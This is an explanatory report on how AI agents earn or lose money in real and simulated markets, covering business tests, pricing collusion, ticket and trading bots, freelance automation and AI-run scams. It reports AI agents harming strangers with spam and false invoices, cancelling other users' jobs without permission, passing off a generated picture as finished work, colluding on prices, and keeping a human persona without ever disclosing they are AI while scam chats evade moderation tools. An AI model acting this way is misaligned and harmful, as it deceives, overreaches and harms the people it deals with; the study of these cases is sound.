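The newest models still struggle to earn money outside a simulation. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, three models each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). All 15 businesses lost money. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 sales and lost an average of $203 per business, while Gemini 4 Neon made one sale and lost $256. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but ranked first with a loss of only $89, largely because it spent so little on advertising. The test lasted only 77 hours, so it is weak evidence of what the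 agents could earn in a year.

Agents can do harm even when they earn nothing. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test with fewer rules. Seven agents each got $300 and an unlocked computer, and were told to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked them, then billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and sent them spam. Together the agents earned nothing and cost nearly $3,200 to run. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices at once, but each recipient still had to work out whether the bill was real.

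In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) argue that losses may push agents towards such conduct. Many of the agent-run businesses in their simulations went bankrupt, and financial pressure changed which tools the agents chose to make the money back. The researchers had included harmful options among those tools, such as dark-web activities, so the experiment shows that a struggling agent may accept such options but doesn't show whether it would look for them unprompted. If the argument holds, the risk is greatest among operators whose agents are failing, and those operators may also be the least able to pay compensation.

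### When a better agent does the bargaining

A shop's agent may soon deal mostly with other agents that buy for consumers. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market the company tested in December 2025, in which agents represented both buyers and sellers. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and the company gave each a $100 budget. Their agents then advertised and haggled on the company's messaging system without consulting them. In the version of the market whose deals people carried out, the agents agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

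Anthropic secretly ran three other versions of the market. In two of them, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller, weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, a seller with Opus got $2.68 more on average, and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences are large given that the median price was $12. One broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and for $65 when Opus did. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

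People with the weaker agent, Haiku, mostly did not notice. They rated the fairness of their deals 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 was perfectly fair, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 participants who had each model once, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. Participants saw the results of all four markets before ranking them, but could not see which model had produced each one. A real customer would see only one outcome and would find it even harder to tell.

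Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on its prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of people who gave that instruction, so users could not make up for a weak model with this prompt. The participants were colleagues trading miscellaneous items, and the agents on both sides came from the same company. Anthropic's result suggests that if a retailer paid for the strongest model and its customers used a free one, the retailer would gain a little on each sale and few customers would complain.

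### How pricing software learns to keep prices high

The vending agents formed cartels by writing to each other, but pricing software can reach a similar result without communicating. Economists call it algorithmic collusion when software holds prices above the competitive level, whether or not the firms that use it have any agreement.

The standard demonstration is by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They simulated two firms selling similar products, each with its own Q-learning algorithm. Q-learning is a simple method of trial and error. The algorithm keeps a table with an estimate, Q, of how much profit each possible price will bring in the long run, given the prices that both firms charged last time. After every period it updates the entry for the price it has just tried:

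new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit this period + δ × best Q available next period)

Here α is the speed of learning and δ is the weight on future profit, which was 0.95 in the main experiment. At first, each algorithm often picks one of 15 prices at random. Over time, it does this less and picks the price with the highest Q more often. It is not programmed with any concept of a cartel or a competitor.

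To measure how far the algorithms got from competition, Calvano and colleagues used the profit gain:

profit gain = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit gain is 0 under full competition and 1 if the firms earn as much as they would if a single company owned them both. For example, if a firm would earn $100 a day under competition and $180 under a monopoly, and it earns $164, its profit gain is 64/80, or 0.8. The average was about 0.85 in the main experiment, 0.64 with three firms, and 0.56 with four.

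High profits alone do not prove collusion, because badly designed software might fail to discover that a lower price would win customers. So after the algorithms had settled on their prices, the researchers forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price in response, which wiped out the first one's gain. Both then raised their prices in steps, and within several periods they were roughly back where they had started. The retaliatory cut punishes undercutting, which nothing did in the vending cartel. Each algorithm's estimate of the profit from undercutting includes the poor profits that follow, so it learns to keep its price high.

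Critics doubt that this would happen in a real market. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, argue that the algorithms learn far too slowly. Those in the main experiment needed an average of about 850,000 periods to settle, which is more than 2,000 years for a shop that changes its prices daily. A firm could train the software in a simulation first, but the simulation would have to resemble the real market, including the rival's software.

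Other researchers doubt that the algorithms learn to collude. Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024), in *Collusion by Mistake*, argue that high prices can result from too little experimentation. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2024), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing*, found that prices fell much closer to the competitive level when the algorithm also calculated what it would have earned at prices it had not charged. Better software should lower prices if they are high mainly because of poor learning, but it could make high prices more stable if the algorithms have learned to punish rivals' price cuts. The test with the forced price cut supports the punishment explanation, at least for the algorithms that Calvano and colleagues studied.

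The best field evidence comes from petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available around 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) found that margins rose after stations adopted the software, but only at stations with competitors nearby. Where exactly two stations competed, margins rose only if both adopted it. Better demand prediction alone should have raised margins at stations without rivals too. The researchers had to infer adoption from sudden changes in stations' pricing, and they could not see how the software worked.

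### Language models as pricing agents

A language model needs no long training period because it already contains a good deal of information about business. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put GPT-4 in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used. Two agents set their prices in each of 300 rounds. Before each decision, each agent received the recent prices, its own sales and profits, and the plans it had written in earlier rounds. The agents could not communicate, and their instructions did not mention collusion.

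The agents set prices well above the competitive level, and harmless-looking differences in the prompt affected how high they went. One version emphasised long-run profit and included an instruction not to undermine profitability. The other included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Both led to high prices, but the first led to higher ones, and agents given that prompt wrote more often in their plans about avoiding a price war. A manager could write either prompt in good faith, but one who wanted higher prices could choose the first without leaving written evidence that a prosecutor would recognise as a plan to collude.

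Researchers have since found collusion in other settings, as well as ways to break it up. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), Agrawal, Teo and colleagues had language models act as buyers and sellers, and found that sellers coordinated more when they could message one another. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), Keppo, Li and colleagues argue that earlier studies made collusion too easy by pairing identical agents. In their experiments, identical agents priced 22% above the competitive level, but only 10% above it when one agent put less weight on the future than the other. Adding competitors also broke up the collusion, but pairing models of different sizes did not, because the smaller model tended to follow the larger one's lead.

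Those findings make the number of suppliers important. If most shops in a town rent their pricing agent from the same company, the agents will be as alike as the ones in the first experiments. Opus 5.5's refusal to join cartels might not help. A model can reject every written proposal to fix prices and still independently avoid cutting prices because it predicts that competitors would retaliate.

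Real markets have other defences that simulations usually leave out. High margins attract new sellers, and the fall in profit gain from 0.85 to 0.56 as the number of firms rises from two to four suggests how much entrants might help. Customers can wait, complain or tell their friends, whereas simulated customers react only to today's price. A company also risks lawsuits, and its managers can overrule the software. But entry is slow or impossible in some markets, such as flats in a city with little land to build on. The German stations also kept their higher margins even though drivers could compare prices on their phones.

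### Why collusion without an agreement is hard to prosecute

The main American law against price fixing, section 1 of the Sherman Act, covers contracts, combinations and conspiracies, so a violation requires an agreement. A firm that watches its competitor's prices and matches them does not break the law, even if both end up charging more. Courts have been reluctant to change this because an order to stop would be hard to write. A judge could hardly tell a petrol station to ignore the prices of a competitor across the street, and ordering it to charge the competitive price would make the court a price regulator.

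An agreement between people to fix prices is illegal even if software carries it out. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty to agreeing on prices with other sellers and using algorithms to carry out the agreement. The vending agents would also have given a prosecutor plenty of evidence, since Sol proposed the $2.15 floor by email and the others accepted. If neither operator knew about the emails, a court would still have to decide whether the operators had agreed to anything. Two Q-learning algorithms leave only a record of prices and a table of numbers as evidence.

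Harrington (2018), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, proposes making certain pricing algorithms illegal in themselves. Investigators could test a firm's software as Calvano and colleagues did, by feeding it invented prices and checking whether it punishes a competitor's price cut. The test would work best on software that behaves the same way each time. With a language model, the result might depend on the prompt, which the firm could change before the test.

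American cases have so far mostly concerned shared pricing software, which leaves more evidence. RealPage sells a program that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Department of Justice and eight states sued the company, alleging that it helped landlords avoid competing by basing its recommendations on their competitors' confidential lease data. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage may not use competitors' current non-public data to recommend rents, and may train its models on competitors' non-public data only once it is at least 12 months old. It must also change features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents. The company paid the government no fine and admitted no wrongdoing. In separate lawsuits by renters, more than two dozen landlords agreed to pay a total of over $141 million.

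Hotel guests in Las Vegas lost a similar case, *Gibson v. Cendyn*, in August 2025, when a federal appeals court ruled that hotels do not restrain trade merely by each choosing the same pricing software. The guests had not claimed on appeal that the hotels agreed with one another or that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data. Together, the two cases make it fairly clear that software companies can lower their legal risk by keeping each client's private data separate, but neither case restricts software that learns from public prices.

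### State laws on shared and personalised pricing

California has made cases about shared pricing software easier to bring. Its law AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data to influence a price. The law bans using or supplying one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also bans coercing anyone into adopting the recommended price, even if no conspiracy is proven. Perhaps its most important change is that a plaintiff no longer has to allege, when filing suit, facts that tend to rule out the possibility that the firms acted independently. Outsiders seldom know such facts before they have seen internal documents. A companion law, SB 763, raised the maximum criminal fine for a company from $1 million to $6 million.

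New York went further for housing. Since December 2025, landlords there may not knowingly or recklessly set rents on the advice of software that coordinates prices among landlords, whether or not the data it uses is public. But both states' laws target tools that connect competitors. If two shops each build their own agent, and each agent learns not to start a price war, a plaintiff would struggle to show that either law applies.

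Software can also raise prices for individual customers, using data such as their location or past purchases to estimate how much each will pay. This personalised pricing needs no cooperation between sellers, so competition law seldom applies, and lawmakers have mostly relied on disclosure. Since 2022, the European Union's consumer rules have required sellers to say when they personalise a price by automated means. In New York, a law that took effect in November 2025 requires most businesses that do this to display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data", with a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation.

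Such a notice lets a wary customer leave before paying, which raises d. But the customer can't tell from it whether they are getting a discount or paying extra, or what anyone else paid. The people with weaker agents in Project Deal had the same problem, as did the guessers in the coin-jar experiment, who knew that their adviser was biased but not by how much.

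## Bots that compete with people for tickets, bets and paid work

Operators of bots that buy concert tickets the moment they go on sale make money because software can fill in a checkout form faster than a person can, and can do so from hundreds of accounts at once. Some bots that bet on elections and some agents that write product descriptions also win by being faster or cheaper than people. Bots that compete this way do not need to mislead the people they beat, and may never communicate with them.

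Whether people as a group end up poorer depends on how much of this competition creates value and how much only transfers it. An activity creates value when the people it affects gain more in total than they lose. Suppose a translator charges $100 for a letter that is worth $300 to the client, and could have earned $60 doing something else in that time. The translation creates $240 of value, of which the client gets $200 and the translator $40. But when two people try to buy the last ticket to a show, being quicker only transfers value, because one person gets the seat at the other's expense.

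### How ticket bots make money

Artists often charge less than the most eager fans would pay, because they want a full hall or don't want to look greedy. Whoever gets the tickets first can collect the difference. Suppose a broker's software buys 500 tickets at $80 each for a show where latecomers will pay $200. The broker resells 450 of them through a site that keeps 15% of each sale, or $30.

- The broker receives 450 × $170 = $76,500 and has paid 500 × $80 = $40,000, so it earns $36,500 before the cost of its software and accounts.
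- The resale site earns 450 × $30 = $13,500.
- The 450 buyers pay 450 × $120 = $54,000 more than face value.

The buyers' extra $54,000 covers the broker's profit, the site's fees and the $4,000 that the broker spent on 50 seats nobody used.

Resale can create value. If a seat goes to a fan who would pay $250 instead of one who would pay only $100, it goes to someone who values it $150 more, at least if willingness to pay is a fair measure. That measure favours a rich person's mild interest over a poor person's passion. But Shearer (2026) argues in *How to Save Audiences $11 Billion on Live Events* that fans could resell to each other without professional brokers. He estimates that brokers and ticket sites' service charges together add more than $11 billion a year to the price of live events in the United States. He grants that brokers sometimes sell below face value, but says they sell above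 it much more often, and he wants regulators to treat resale above face value as an unfair practice.

### The BOTS Act

Congress passed the Better Online Ticket Sales Act, or BOTS Act, in 2016. It bans getting around the controls that a ticket seller uses to enforce purchase limits or the order in which people buy. It also bans reselling tickets that the reseller knew, or should have known, were obtained that way. The act applies whether or not someone uses a bot, so a broker who paid people to open hundreds of accounts by hand could also break it. It covers only event tickets, so it doesn't apply to bots that buy up game consoles or trainers.

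The FTC, which enforces the act along with the states, brought its first cases in January 2021, more than four years after the law took effect. Three New York brokers agreed to $31 million in penalties but paid only $3.7 million because they could not afford the rest. In August 2025 the FTC sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland broker, accusing it of using thousands of accounts to buy nearly 380,000 tickets in just over a year.

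Two more cases followed in 2026. In July, Elite Events and Tickets, a broker in Georgia, agreed to pay $300,000 over allegations that it had illegally bought millions of dollars' worth of tickets and resold them at high profits (Sicurella, 2026, *Georgia firm faces FTC fine for reselling tickets to Megan Moroney, Metallica*). In October the FTC announced a suit against REPS & Company (*FTC Sues Ticket Broker REPS & Company Over Illegal Ticket-Buying Tactics*, 2026). WSOC-TV's *US government tries to crack down on alleged resale ticket schemes* (2026), which names the Justice Department as the plaintiff, reports that the broker bought more than 18 million tickets and made $120 million reselling them. The $120 million is presumably profit, since it comes to less than $7 a ticket and few tickets sell for that little. Such a small profit per ticket suggests that the business depends on enormous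 volume.

A ticket broker has almost no V to lose in the first section's inequality, m > dV + qF, because people on a resale site rarely know who is selling to them, so only the expected penalty, qF, can deter a broker. Long gaps between cases keep q low, and in the 2021 cases F fell to about an eighth of what the FTC had won because the brokers could not pay the full amount.

Ticket sellers could do more to stop the bots than any regulator, but their incentives are mixed. Ticketmaster sells new tickets and also runs a resale marketplace, so it can charge a fee when a broker buys a ticket and more fees when the broker resells it there. In September 2025 the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its owner, Live Nation, alleging that the companies knowingly let brokers exceed purchase limits. Live Nation disputes this. Promoters also benefit when a broker buys 500 seats in the first minute,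 because the broker takes on the risk that some go unsold. But a fan who pays $200 for an $80 ticket has less to spend on T-shirts and drinks, and may blame the artist for the price.

Restaurants have a clearer reason to fight bots. A table usually costs nothing to reserve, so a reseller can abandon the bookings it fails to sell, leaving the restaurant with empty seats. Since February 2025, New York has banned websites from listing reservations without the restaurant's agreement.

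### Who wins in prediction markets

On the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. A price of 60 cents roughly means traders see a 60% chance. People traded $28.4 billion on Polymarket and $24.4 billion on Kalshi between January 2024 and March 2026, according to *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (2026). Traders bet against each other, so before fees, each dollar one trader makes is a dollar another loses.

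Nobody has to declare that an account is a bot, so the best evidence uses heavy trading as a stand-in for bot use. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) sorts traders in Kalshi's election markets by how many trades they made.

| Number of trades | Share of users | Share of money traded | Return per dollar traded, after fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −55.9% |
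| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −9.6% |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −9.5% |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −1.6% |
| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% |

Someone with more than 5,000 trades is either watching the market constantly or using software, and the data can't tell the two apart. Still, only this group made money. People who traded once did worst per dollar, though they may have seen the bet as a way to back their candidate, and they put in very little. If we multiply each group's rate of loss by its share of the money, about half of all losses fell on people who made 11 to 100 trades. These are probably keen amateurs, who had enough interest to keep playing but no advantage over the professionals. (The figures do not quite balance, since the heaviest traders gained somewhat more than the other groups lost.)

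*Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) found a similar concentration, with the largest 1% of wallets, or trading accounts, responsible for 79.2% of the money traded. But one person may use several wallets and several people may share one, as *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out. An operator with a hundred bots using separate wallets could therefore make trading look less concentrated than it is.

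Some of the profit is nearly free of risk. If "yes" costs 48 cents and "no" costs 49 cents, anyone who buys both pays 97 cents and is certain to get a dollar back. The profit goes to whoever spots the mispricing first. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) estimates that traders made about $39.6 million on Polymarket from mispricings like this, including mismatches between related markets.

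A general-purpose language model is not an easy way to earn these profits. *Prediction Arena* (2026) gave leading models money to trade on real markets in early 2026. Over the same month, one group of models lost an average of 22.6% on Kalshi and 1.1% on Polymarket, where they could choose their own markets. Luck alone could move returns by 5%, so a month is too short to rank the models, but luck of that size doesn't explain the loss on Kalshi. A user who lets such an agent trade their savings may end up among the losers in the table above.

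### What other traders get in return

People who lose money to trading bots also benefit from them. A bot that always offers to buy at 59 cents and sell at 61 lets a casual trader trade immediately, at a price one cent worse than the midpoint. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011) found in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* that a change that made automated trading easier on the New York Stock Exchange narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices for large stocks. In the Kalshi data, the trades that moved prices most came from traders whose positions proved most accurate on average. That helps anyone who uses the price as a forecast, including people who never bet.

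Competing purely on speed is harder to defend. Suppose that news makes a contract worth 70 cents while someone's old offer to sell at 60 is still open. The first bot to accept the offer gains 10 cents at that person's expense. If a rival's bot is a thousandth of a second behind, both operators have paid for faster equipment, but the winner's extra speed changes little except who gets the 10 cents, because the price was about to be corrected anyway.

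In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) measured such races on the London Stock Exchange using records of both failed and successful attempts to trade. In each of the largest stocks, a race took place about once a minute and typically lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about 20% of trading volume. They estimated that a market design without races would cut the cost of trading by 17%, because people who post offers currently charge more to cover what they lose to the fastest bots. One proposed design collects orders for a fraction of a second and then fills them all at a single price, so a tiny lead in speed gives no advantage.

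Competing for profits on cryptocurrency networks can cost bots more than they win. *There Will Be Spam* (2026) studied bots that profit from how transactions are ordered, many of which make large numbers of speculative attempts in the hope that one succeeds. When only successful transactions were counted, 60% of the bots on the Optimism network and 82% on Base were profitable. Including the cost of attempts that achieved nothing reduced those figures to 24% and 28%. On Ethereum, the share fell only from 75% to 73%.

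### Paid work that agents can finish

Freelance work differs from tickets because an agent that does a job well produces something. If a model acceptably translates the letter in the earlier example for $2, the client saves $98 and the translator loses $40, which is how much more the job was worth to them than their alternative. Total value rises by $58, though nobody compensates the translator.

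*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of the same name that measures how often AI agents can do paid freelance work. It consists of 240 real projects from freelancers on Upwork, a large online freelance marketplace, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the average price was $632.60, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

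The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8%, Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. Longer projects were no harder for the models than short ones. Some failures involved passing off poor work as good. When asked to redesign a bathroom, GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model and, instead of rendering it properly, supplied an attractive picture from an image generator.

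These rates are still too low for an operator to bid on everything. The testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If clients paid only for accepted work, and accepted projects had the average price, an agent would earn about $100 per attempt (0.158 × $632.60). An operator who spent the full $150 each time would lose money, and clients would waste time checking the 84% of submissions that failed. The operator could do better by choosing work that agents are good at, such as sound effects, logos and reports, or by paying someone to check the results. The index also leaves out projects that require talking to the client.

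Newer models have the same weakness on different tasks. Epoch AI, a research institute, tests models on its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models met about 65% of the institute's grading criteria in October 2026. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the standard the institute expects of employees.

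### Freelancers' orders and pay

An agent can take work from professionals without matching their quality, because many clients will accept worse work if it is nearly free. Freelancers also compete with ChatGPT subscriptions, because clients can ask ChatGPT themselves instead of placing an order with a person or an agent on a marketplace.

Within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, freelance writers on Upwork were getting 2% fewer jobs and earning 5.2% less per month, with the most experienced hit hardest, according to TheWrap's *Study Finds ChatGPT Drives Down Freelance Work, Pay*. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* covers a study of 1.4 million job posts, which found that posts for easily automated work fell 21% compared with posts for manual work.

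Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers and 2.26 million contracts until March 2026. They scored each type of work by the share of its tasks that would take at most half as long with a language model, then compared changes in demand before and after ChatGPT. Contracts for translation, the most exposed type of work, fell by 7.0% relative to work with no exposure, and by 9.6% in the last year of data. In exposed work, education, experience and reviews became worse predictors of who got hired, while price became a better one. The researchers think this is because AI evens out quality, so clients see less reason to pay for a better freelancer. Their data leaves out anyone who had closed their account, so the true fall in contracts may be larger.

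New freelancers seem to be losing the most. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese analysis, reports that entry-level job posts on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. It adds that Upwork has acknowledged that AI has affected contracts of $500 or less. Work on AI itself has grown. Contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in a year, but the average income from each fell by 13%.

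A joint report by Upwork and OpenAI, *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), is more optimistic. It found that job posts related to AI offered fixed budgets about 52% higher than other posts in the same field and month. Content writing, which people often do in ChatGPT, lost posts more than twice as fast as the site as a whole, but 20 of the 63 fields compared did not fit this simple pattern of replacement. Both companies have a commercial interest in concluding that freelancers still have a future. The budgets are also only what clients offered, so they are little evidence of whether the freelancers who lost writing jobs can do the new ones.

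Upwork (2026) told investors that spending per contract reached a record in the third quarter, 9% higher than a year before. If small contracts disappear, that average rises even when nobody earns more. The company has also begun letting AI agents post jobs and search for freelancers directly. An agent that can't finish a task may therefore hire a person, which would return some of the work to people.

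### Why everyone may want an agent and lose by it

Suppose 100 fans want 50 tickets, and each values a ticket at $100 more than its price. An agent that gets to the front of the queue costs $20. The table shows what one fan can expect to gain.

| | Nobody else has an agent | Everybody else has one |
|---|---|---|
| Fan without an agent | $50 | About $0 |
| Fan with an agent | About $80 | $30 |

Getting an agent is the better choice in both columns, so everyone gets one. Each fan's chance of getting a ticket is then 50% again, but their expected gain falls from $50 to $30 because they each pay $20 to whoever sells the agents. If the agent also saves its user an hour of queueing that the user values at $25, all 100 fans are better off with agents, because the time saved is worth more than the $20 they pay. A lottery for tickets would remove the advantage of speed, though it would reward people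 who entered under several names.

Freelancers face a similar choice about whether to use generative AI. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with 30 online freelancers in Bangladesh, most of whom used it. Most of these users expected it to shrink their market but thought it would replace other people. Freelancers who refuse to use it work more slowly than their competitors. Once everybody uses it, clients expect faster work and set prices accordingly. Clients therefore gain at least part of what freelancers lose, unlike the case of fans, who spend $20 without ending up better off.

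### Separate agents that share a resource

Even agents that are free to cooperate can waste what their users share. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served every user with a team of agents that each served one user. It tested five models in 77 scenarios, usually 20 times each, across four settings where the users could not all get what they wanted.

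- Researchers shared an overnight budget for AI computing.
- Programmers shared one or two testing machines before a software release.
- Patients with urgent problems needed appointments at a fully booked clinic.
- Groups of friends or travellers shared a food order or a booking, and one of them had a particular request.

The first three rows of results below are for teams whose agents could message each other. Scores in the first two settings are percentages of the best achievable result. For the clinic, the score is the share of urgent cases in which the urgent patient was seen in time and the displaced patient was rebooked.

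| Setting | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth setting, the single agent met the particular request about twice as often as the teams. Teams that shared the computing budget scored 7% and 2% when their agents could not message each other. At the clinic, however, Opus 5's agents did better without messages.

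This seems to be due less to greed than to agents failing to act or to read their messages. In the computing task, many agents did nothing, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four agents to sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents canceled or shrank other users' jobs without permission several times per run, but the group usually scored higher in those runs, presumably because an agent was setting priorities. With group orders, the agent placing the order had often not yet read the message containing the request. When Paliskara and colleagues blocked it from ordering until it had read its messages, 73% of Opus 5's failed runs succeeded on a second try, compared with 46% when they changed nothing.

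The experiment is therefore better evidence of bad coordination than of a wasteful race, and some of its remedies are simple. Adding three instructions raised the score of Opus 5's separate agents at the clinic to 95.3%, above the single agent's. A clinic can give every agent the same instructions, and a company can appoint one agent to lead the others, but nobody can do that for the agents of 50,000 strangers who want the same concert tickets.

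Identical agents may also get in each other's way, because with identical information they tend to make the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had up to eight jobs to complete. Groups running on the model Sol completed 6.0 on average. The average rose to 7.25 when the researchers gave each agent a different number, and fell to 5.12 when they gave all nine the same number. Even an arbitrary difference can thus spread agents across the options, though the number made no difference to Haiku's agents, which all chose the same option every time.

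## Fake accounts and scam agents run for money

A scam agent has nothing to offer, unlike most of the agents described so far, which sell something or do some work, even if badly. Its operator earns money only when someone believes a false story, and a company that rents out fake accounts earns money when readers mistake the accounts for ordinary people. Both businesses existed long before language models, but they needed a lot of staff.

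### What a cheap conversation changes

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fraud ring holds 10,000 conversations and one in 1,000 ends with a victim paying $2,000. The ring takes in $20,000. If human staff cost $2 per conversation, the ring spends $20,000 and breaks even. If an AI agent does the same work for $0.05 per conversation, the ring spends $500 and makes a profit of $19,500.

The agent also makes more people worth targeting. With human staff, the ring needs $2,000 from each victim to cover its costs. With the agent, it breaks even at $50 from each victim, or with one $2,000 victim in every 40,000 conversations. Herley (2012) argued in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* that scammers deliberately tell absurd stories so that sceptical people drop out at once and scammers can spend their time on those likely to pay. An operator with a nearly free agent has less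 reason to filter people this way, so it can try more plausible stories on people who are warier or have less to steal.

Real fraud rings do not yet have the costs in this example. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders from the compounds in Southeast Asia that run romance-investment scams. A scammer befriends or courts the victim online for weeks, then persuades them to put money into a fake investment platform. Most interviewees were low-level workers, many of them victims of trafficking. In one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff made first contact with victims and built trust, mostly by following scripts. The other 13% took the money, laundered it and managed the rest.

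All 34 insiders asked about AI from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day, for example to translate messages or draft replies. None described an agent that ran the whole trust-building stage, mainly because trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to a model. Gressel and colleagues expect this to change as models get cheaper and police raid more compounds. But insiders said they would not trust software with the final stage, when a mistake could waste weeks of preparation. If agents won the trust of far more victims, the number of people skilled at taking the victims' money would then limit the scams.

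### A week of talking to a person and an agent

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an agent could build trust as well as a person. They told 22 volunteers, mostly from a university community, that they would chat with two people for a week as part of a study of online relationships. But one partner was an agent that ran mainly on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Both partners followed a friendly, non-romantic plan based on scammers' training materials. The volunteers chatted with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, and on the seventh day each partner asked them to install a harmless app.

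The volunteers trusted the agent more than the human partner. The difference was clear on the combined trust score (p = 0.007) and strongest for emotional trust, but two of the component scales, including reliability, showed no significant difference. When the agent recommended an app, 46% installed it, compared with 18% when the human partner did. Volunteers also sent the agent 70% to 80% of their messages. Several praised it as a good listener, and one called the conversations "almost addictive".

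Those percentages amount to about ten people and four people, so the experiment gives only a rough idea of the difference. The two partners also recommended different apps, a productivity app for the agent and a puzzle for the human, and some volunteers may have preferred the productivity app. The human partners had six hours of training and chatted as part of their ordinary jobs. The researchers point out that real scammers have months of practice and that many work under threat of violence. Ten of the 32 people who began the main study dropped out. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can keep up a friendship for a week without being found out, but weaker evidence that it would steal more than a professional scammer.

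Some volunteers wondered whether they were talking to software, but a simple excuse usually reassured them. When the researchers instructed GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 to maintain a human persona and then asked them directly whether they were AI, none ever disclosed it. Meta's moderation tool Llama Guard 3 flagged 98% of simulated tax scams, which contain threats and demands for money, but neither it nor two rival tools correctly flagged any of 250 simulated romance-scam conversations. Those conversations covered only the friendly early stages, in which almost every message is harmless by itself.

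### How much fraud involves AI

Americans reported losing a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, 25% more than in 2024, according to FTC figures cited in Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026). The FBI, which collects its own reports of online crime, counted almost $21 billion. The two totals should not be added together, because the FTC's database includes reports from other government agencies. Most victims report nothing, and the FTC estimates that the true cost in 2024 may have been as high as $195.9 billion, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*.

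In 2025 the FBI counted AI-related cases separately for the first time. It recorded 22,364 complaints and nearly $893 million in losses, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. That is about 4% of all losses reported to the FBI. AI-related cases made up about 7% of investment scam losses, or $632 million of $8.6 billion, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

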